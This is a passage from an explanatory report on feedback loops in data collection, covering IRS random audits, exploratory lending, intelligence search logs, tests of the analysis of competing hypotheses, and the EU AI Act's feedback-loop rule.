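- The first contains 1,500 returns. The IRS groups returns by how much they might teach it about new or rarely seen kinds of error, then chooses at random from each group. Every return has some chance of selection.
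- The second contains 2,500 returns, chosen because an audit is likely to change the tax by a large amount.

The first sample explores, as Eva did when it tested little-known types of traveller. But the programme as a whole has shrunk. It audited 14,200 returns for 2015, about 4,000 a year for 2017 and 2018, and only the 1,500 in the first sample for 2020. If nothing else changes, cutting a sample from 14,200 to 4,000 nearly doubles the standard error, and cutting it to 1,500 triples it. Better grouping may make up some of the loss. The number of EITC returns in the sample has fallen from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500 a year. The Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA (2025), found that the smaller sample had already made the estimated rate of improper payments less precise for fiscal year 2022.

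IRS officials told GAO that they might fill the gaps with results from ordinary audits. Auditors chose returns for those audits because the returns looked suspicious, so using the results could bring back the problem the programme was meant to solve. Weighting could correct for this only if the IRS knew each return's chance of an ordinary audit and that chance was never zero.

The IRS plans to judge the new design partly by how many audits lead to no change in the tax, according to a follow-up to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). An exploratory sample will do badly by that measure. But an audit that finds an honest taxpayer helps the IRS estimate how many taxpayers are honest, and counting it as a failure would push the programme back towards returns that already look suspicious.

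### Whether the random audits continue in 2026

The programme still exists. Its chief signed instructions for its audits that took effect on 20 August 2026 (IRS, 2026). The instructions don't show how many audits staff are carrying out, and the public can no longer see recent results. An updated estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time, was due in autumn 2025. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Trump administration had held it up. The estimate was still missing in mid-November 2026, according to *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (EconoTimes, 2026).

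The delay matters less than it may seem for judging recent policy, because the missing estimate covers 2023 and the audits take years to finish and analyse. The IRS's figures for 2020 and 2021 were projections that assumed people were as honest as they had been in 2014 to 2016, so they couldn't have shown a change in behaviour.

Staff cuts may do more lasting damage. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials warned that fewer audits would mean less data on outcomes, perhaps too little to train new models or retrain old ones when tax law changes. The IRS might then have to choose audits with models trained on taxpayers' behaviour under earlier laws.

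### Accepting cases in order to learn

A lender faces a similar choice with a kind of applicant it has rarely approved. Suppose it gains $100 when a borrower repays and loses $400 when one defaults, so it breaks even if 80% repay. It thinks the repayment rate for these applicants is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. The average is 75%, so the next loan has an expected loss of $25, and a lender that considered only that loan would refuse it.

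But suppose it makes 20 trial loans, at an expected cost of $500, and continues only if at least 16 borrowers repay. If the true repayment rate is 90%, the trial meets that threshold 96% of the time, and each later loan earns $50 on average. If the true rate is 60%, the trial meets it 5% of the time. With 1,000 more applicants, the trial has an expected benefit of about $21,000.

Wei studied this kind of decision in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), using a simplified model in which all applicants look alike. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, it should accept applicants as long as the estimated repayment rate is above a cut-off. The cut-off starts below the break-even rate and rises as the lender sees more outcomes. Suppose the lender breaks even at 80%. An estimate of about 78% could come from 7 repayments on 9 loans, in which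 case the true rate could easily be above 80% and another loan may be worth making for what it reveals. If the same estimate comes from 780 repayments on 1,000 loans, the lender can be fairly sure that the true rate is below 80%, and it should stop.

A lender that stops lending to a group gets no new data on it, so it never starts again. In the example, it would permanently refuse about 4% of groups whose true repayment rate was 90%, because too many of their first 20 borrowers happened to default. That may be acceptable if distant profits count for little. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, Wei shows that the best policies always keep some chance of accepting an applicant, because a mistaken refusal would otherwise cost it money forever. The same is true if repayment rates can change, since even a correct refusal may eventually become a mistake.

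In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2020) showed that when applicants have different files, a lender that starts with a poorly chosen strict cut-off and learns only from the people it accepts may never find the best policy. They proposed randomising decisions so that everyone has some chance of acceptance, and people who look more likely to repay have a higher chance. The lender can then use each person's chance of acceptance to weight their outcome. In one version, the lender accepts everyone above the cut-off and randomises only below it, so nobody who looks creditworthy is refused at random.

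### Who bears the cost

Exploration burdens people whom nobody suspects. In Greece, travellers who took a test had to isolate for one or two days while they waited for the result. A randomly chosen taxpayer may have to produce records and answer questions even if the return is accurate. The IRS (2008) told auditors in the programme to make the most of data the agency already held and to minimise intrusion where possible. Random loans can hurt the borrower as well as the lender, and most of those Monedo made left the customer in arrears.

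Testing to gather information also means missing some cases. When Eva used a test to learn about one type of traveller, that test wasn't available to find an infection in a type already known to be risky. Missing those cases is easier to justify if the information will improve many later decisions than if the decision is a one-off or nobody will use the results.

These burdens are fairly small because a test or an audit mainly observes people. By contrast, randomly releasing people accused of serious violence would endanger potential victims without their consent, and better data for later cases would not justify that. Random detention would be wrong too, and would not even produce the missing outcomes. Doctors shouldn't withhold a treatment they know works just to improve a dataset, but they can ethically assign treatments at random when experts don't know which is better and the patients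 agree to take part.

A court or hospital can often randomise something less drastic. If a bail court normally detains people whose predicted risk is above 30%, it could use a lottery for those between 28% and 32%, where the model gives little reason to choose either way. This would measure the true risk near the cut-off, but not for people with a predicted risk of 60%. Researchers can also randomise whether a judge sees a risk score's advice and leave the decision to the judge, as they did with the Public Safety Assessment. Hospitals can give a cheap, harmless test such as an ECG to a random sample of patients, then follow everyone's health.

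Other substitutes require no lottery. Researchers can use differences between judges, as in the bail studies. In Chen and colleagues' method, the most lenient decision-maker provides the tightest lower limit on the true risk, because that person leaves the fewest outcomes missing. Lenders can retrain their models for the worst case within limits estimated from similar files. But these methods reveal little about people whom every judge would jail or every lender would refuse.

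## Search records, independent checks and legal duties

Organisations that can't collect data at random can still weaken a collection loop. They can record how they searched, have outsiders judge what a system selects, look for evidence against their own view, or let someone else choose where to look next. These safeguards can make people less likely to treat the cases they observed as independent confirmation, but they don't supply outcomes for cases nobody observed.

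### Recording searches that found nothing

A search log interrupts the loop at the point where an analyst or engineer turns finds into a belief or a training label. It needs an entry for every search, including those that found nothing, with the place, the time and the reason for looking. The reason matters because a model can change how people search as well as how much. Suppose an intelligence service keeps this log for a year:

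| Site | Reason for the search | Photographs | Sightings | Sightings per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model's high score | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| A | Routine schedule | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| B | Routine schedule | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The routine photographs, which the satellite took at the same hours at both sites, show no difference between sites A and B. Across all photographs, A has seven times as many sightings as B and a higher rate of sightings per photograph, at 17.5% against 10%. But those totals include photographs that the model requested at the hours when trucks usually arrive.

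Staff should start a record of each search when they order it, before anyone knows the result, because otherwise they may not bother to record searches that find nothing. Software can add the model's score and whether the person ordering the search had seen it. An analyst's own explanation for a search may be unreliable. In Leung and Urminsky's food study, few people said they had been looking for confirmation, even though their search terms tended to favor what they already believed.

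The evidence for search logs is indirect. Some of the analysts who misread the Iraq imagery didn't know that collection had increased, so they couldn't have corrected for it. But making the numbers available isn't always enough, because many of the Colombian police captains ignored reporting rates that they could have seen for free. A service would therefore do better to put sightings per photograph in the report itself than to leave the number of photographs in a separate database.

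A log also fails if its entries are wrong. An officer whose promotion depends on finding things has a reason to leave out unsuccessful searches, and a photograph in which clouds block the view shouldn't count as a search that found nothing.

Records should also show which later reports relied on each piece of information, so that staff can correct those reports. The US commission's *Case Study* describes a source on Iraq whose information was used in the October 2002 estimate and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. The intelligence agencies had officially discredited that source almost a year before the speech. The commission thought a uniform rule for recalling or reissuing reports from fabricators could have prevented the error.

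### Rating what a recommender selects

Stray's *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* proposes using quality ratings instead of clicks, so that what analysts click on would no longer influence what the system selects next. People would score a sample of the system's output on the IC Rating Scale, which measures whether a report meets the US intelligence community's standards for analysis. Designers could use the scores to compare two versions of the system. They could also train a model to predict the scores and use its predictions to rank new reports.

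YouTube and Facebook already use predicted survey answers in this way, so it is feasible on a large scale. Their experience doesn't show that ratings would make analysts' reading less one-sided, and Stray did not test the proposal in an intelligence service. Skilled raters are expensive, so there would be far fewer ratings than clicks. Stray left open whether the raters should be randomly selected users or a special team.

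Raters who share the analysts' beliefs could make the problem harder to notice. Suppose they score good reports of activity at site A four out of five, but equally good reports about site B only three, because they find activity there implausible. A model trained on those scores will rank A's reports higher, and its quality scores will then appear to confirm the analysts' assumption. Stray acknowledges that human feedback could make a system as unbiased as a careful analyst, "but not better".

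Even fair raters can miss a biased selection if they judge one report at a time. Ninety excellent reports on site A and ten on site B would all get high marks, even if the two sites were equally important. Raters need to judge the selection as a whole, an option Stray raises. They should also score some reports the recommender passed over. Otherwise there will be no ratings for rejected reports, just as a bail court has no record of how defendants kept in jail would have behaved if released.

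### Looking for evidence against a belief

Richards Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to change both how analysts read evidence and what they look for next. An analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, after allowing for how credible each item is, and finally lists future observations that could change the conclusion.

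For the trucks at site A, the table might look like this:

| Observation | Trucks carry weapons | Trucks carry water |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks appear in 20% of photographs | Consistent | Consistent |
| Guards stand at the gate | Consistent | Consistent |
| Trucks fill up at a public reservoir | Inconsistent | Consistent |

Another hundred photographs of trucks at the gate wouldn't help decide between the explanations. The analyst should ask for photographs that show where the trucks fill up.

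This is good advice, but experiments have not shown that training in ACH makes people follow it. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to receive half a day of ACH training or none. The analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

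| What analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training made analysts think more about which facts were informative, but it didn't make them noticeably more accurate. Only five of the 25 trained analysts judged the tribes solely by the evidence against them, as the method requires.

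That requirement can itself lead to mistakes. Suppose that such trucks carry water at 95 of every 100 sites where they are found, and weapons at the other five. An analyst makes one observation that is twice as likely if the trucks carry weapons, and marks it as inconsistent with water. Water now has one mark against it and weapons have none, so the method favours weapons. But by Bayes' rule, the observation only halves the odds in favour of water, from 19:1 to 9.5:1, so the probability that the trucks carry water is still about 90%.

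The more important result for a collection loop is what analysts planned to look for next. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that trained analysts in the 2019 experiment who suggested future observations were equally likely to name confirming and disconfirming ones. That is better than looking only for confirmation, but it falls short of the deliberate search for contrary evidence that Heuer recommended.

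An experiment with law students came closer to testing a collection decision. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) gave 191 students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them ask six of 24 questions. Half of the 24 questions concerned incriminating information and half exonerating. Students who had learned about the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) favoured exonerating questions, but so did students who had received only general information about biases. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the ACH table.

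Both groups had so little bias that the experiment couldn't show whether ACH reduces it. Several other tests have the same problem. In the 2024 paper, Dhami and colleagues found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts did not show confirmation bias. In an earlier study of 24 people, summarised in the 2019 paper, ACH reduced bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced people, who were less biased to begin with.

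The layout of the table may matter too. In a study of 161 university staff and students by Dhami and colleagues, a table with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns reduced confirmation bias, but the ACH layout did not. Participants only had to read the evidence they were given and judge the hypotheses, so the study doesn't show whether either table would change what people decide to collect.

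Analysts in these experiments had no reputation or long-held belief to defend. In the Iraq case, by contrast, the commission's *Case Study* found that some analysts treated contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes with the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most US agencies thought they were for enriching uranium, and analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. Collecting more contrary evidence won't help if people can explain all of it away. Analysts might avoid this problem by writing down, before a search, which result would lower their confidence and by how much.

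### Letting someone else choose the next search

A service could also have a second team, instead of the analyst, decide what to photograph next. The analyst would explain why site A seems active, and the team would choose targets to test that view. It should choose them before seeing the model's scores, and it would need its own share of satellite time. With five of the 35 photographs each month, the team could keep checking site B after the analyst had lost interest.

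The value of a second team depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of being wrong about a site. Both will be wrong only 4% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 20% of the time if all their errors come from the same informant. In the second case, their agreement adds no evidence. Cryo-EM researchers face a similar problem when they compare two halves of a dataset selected by the same software.

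The Iraq case shows that separating collectors from analysts isn't enough. According to *Case Study*, virtually all US information about Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who made it up. Defense Department collectors failed to vet him properly. CIA analysts, who worked for a different agency, gave his reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Intelligence leaders then failed to tell policymakers about his flaws as a source.

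Checkers also need protection from the people whose views they are testing. KGB officers in London reportedly sent alarming reports they didn't believe themselves, because headquarters wanted such reports. Experiments in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggest that even a small sense of being on one side can affect a judgment. Participants played expert witnesses and received a letter from either the defence or the prosecution stressing that side's position. The letters made their assessments lean towards the side that had hired them. Neither telling participants to consider evidence on both sides nor giving them three alternative scenarios removed the effect.

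Separating the roles has a drawback, because the analyst who knows a site best may also know best how to test a theory about it. Separation can also hide from the analyst how much searching was done. If the second team orders more photographs without telling the analyst, the analyst may mistake the extra sightings for extra activity.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers to address feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or minimize the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. If such loops still arise, developers must counter them with "appropriate mitigation measures". The paragraph doesn't define which measures are appropriate.

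*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) lists the areas in which the Act can classify a system as high-risk, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and access to essential services. Only certain uses within each area are covered. In law enforcement, those uses mainly involve assessing people or evidence, so software that only ranks streets for patrol may not count as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which probably excludes most intelligence tasking.

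Deman opens with the kind of system that could create such a loop. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning algorithm to detect errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. If an algorithm like this learned from the investigations it prompted, it would receive more records of fraud by foreign claimants simply because officials had investigated more of them. Deman does not report whether the Dutch system developed this loop.

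No developer has to comply with the rule yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The regulation left the wording of the feedback-loop rule unchanged and set new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas such as policing and border control | 2 December 2027 |
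| Systems covered by EU product laws, such as those for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

### Models that have stopped learning

The rule doesn't clearly cover a frozen model, one that engineers no longer change. Suppose such a model scores each site by the previous month's sightings. A high score for site A leads an analyst to order more photographs of it, which produce more sightings and another high score. The model's output has influenced its later input, as the rule describes, but the model has not learned since its release.

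*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that the rule is aimed at systems that learn while in use. It adds that developers of frozen models may still have to address loops under Article 15's general requirement for accuracy and robustness. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. It is uncertain whether this covers an analyst who collects accurate but unrepresentative data.

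The Act's introductory text contains a broader warning about biases in data, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This passage on data quality, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, doesn't mention continued learning. Such passages help courts interpret the law but don't create duties themselves.

Organisations that use a high-risk system have separate duties, including ensuring that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This may be the Act's best way to regulate the human part of a collection loop, because a user who photographs only site A is choosing the system's input. The 2026 regulation also recognises that users' actions can cause bias, and it allows users to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct that bias.

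The rules are also unclear about periodic retraining. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that if a developer plans and documents a learning system's later changes during the required initial assessment, those changes don't count as substantial modifications and so don't require a new assessment. But the feedback-loop rule doesn't specify whether a model "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it once a year and release it as a new version.

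Guidance for companies shows how narrowly they could interpret the duty. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests asking whether a system learns after deployment, which inputs it learns from, and how the developer keeps poor outputs out of later training. An employer could answer all these questions well and still not know how the applicants it never interviewed would have performed.

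### Medical devices and policing

Medical devices that contain AI will come under the same EU rule if they qualify as high-risk. However, the EU now allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. How the feedback-loop duty applies to devices may therefore depend on decisions the Commission has not yet made.

In the United States, a 2022 law lets manufacturers get approval in advance for planned changes to a medical device. They can then update a model within the approved plan without applying again. If a plan allows yearly retraining on hospital records, it should specify how engineers will handle the records of patients whom doctors never tested. Otherwise, each update could count those patients as healthy.

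The EU AI Act could make feedback loops in policing hard for developers to detect. It requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them, which its introductory text describes as especially useful for systems that continue to learn. But the same passage, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says this monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data held by police. If that data includes patrol logs and the reasons for stops, a company could be responsible for preventing a loop but lack the data needed to detect it.

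Under the EU AI Act, a police force must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover how officers will use the system and whom it could harm. The force could also use the assessment to explain how forecasts will change patrols and how officers will record searches that find nothing, though the Act does not specifically require it to keep such a record.
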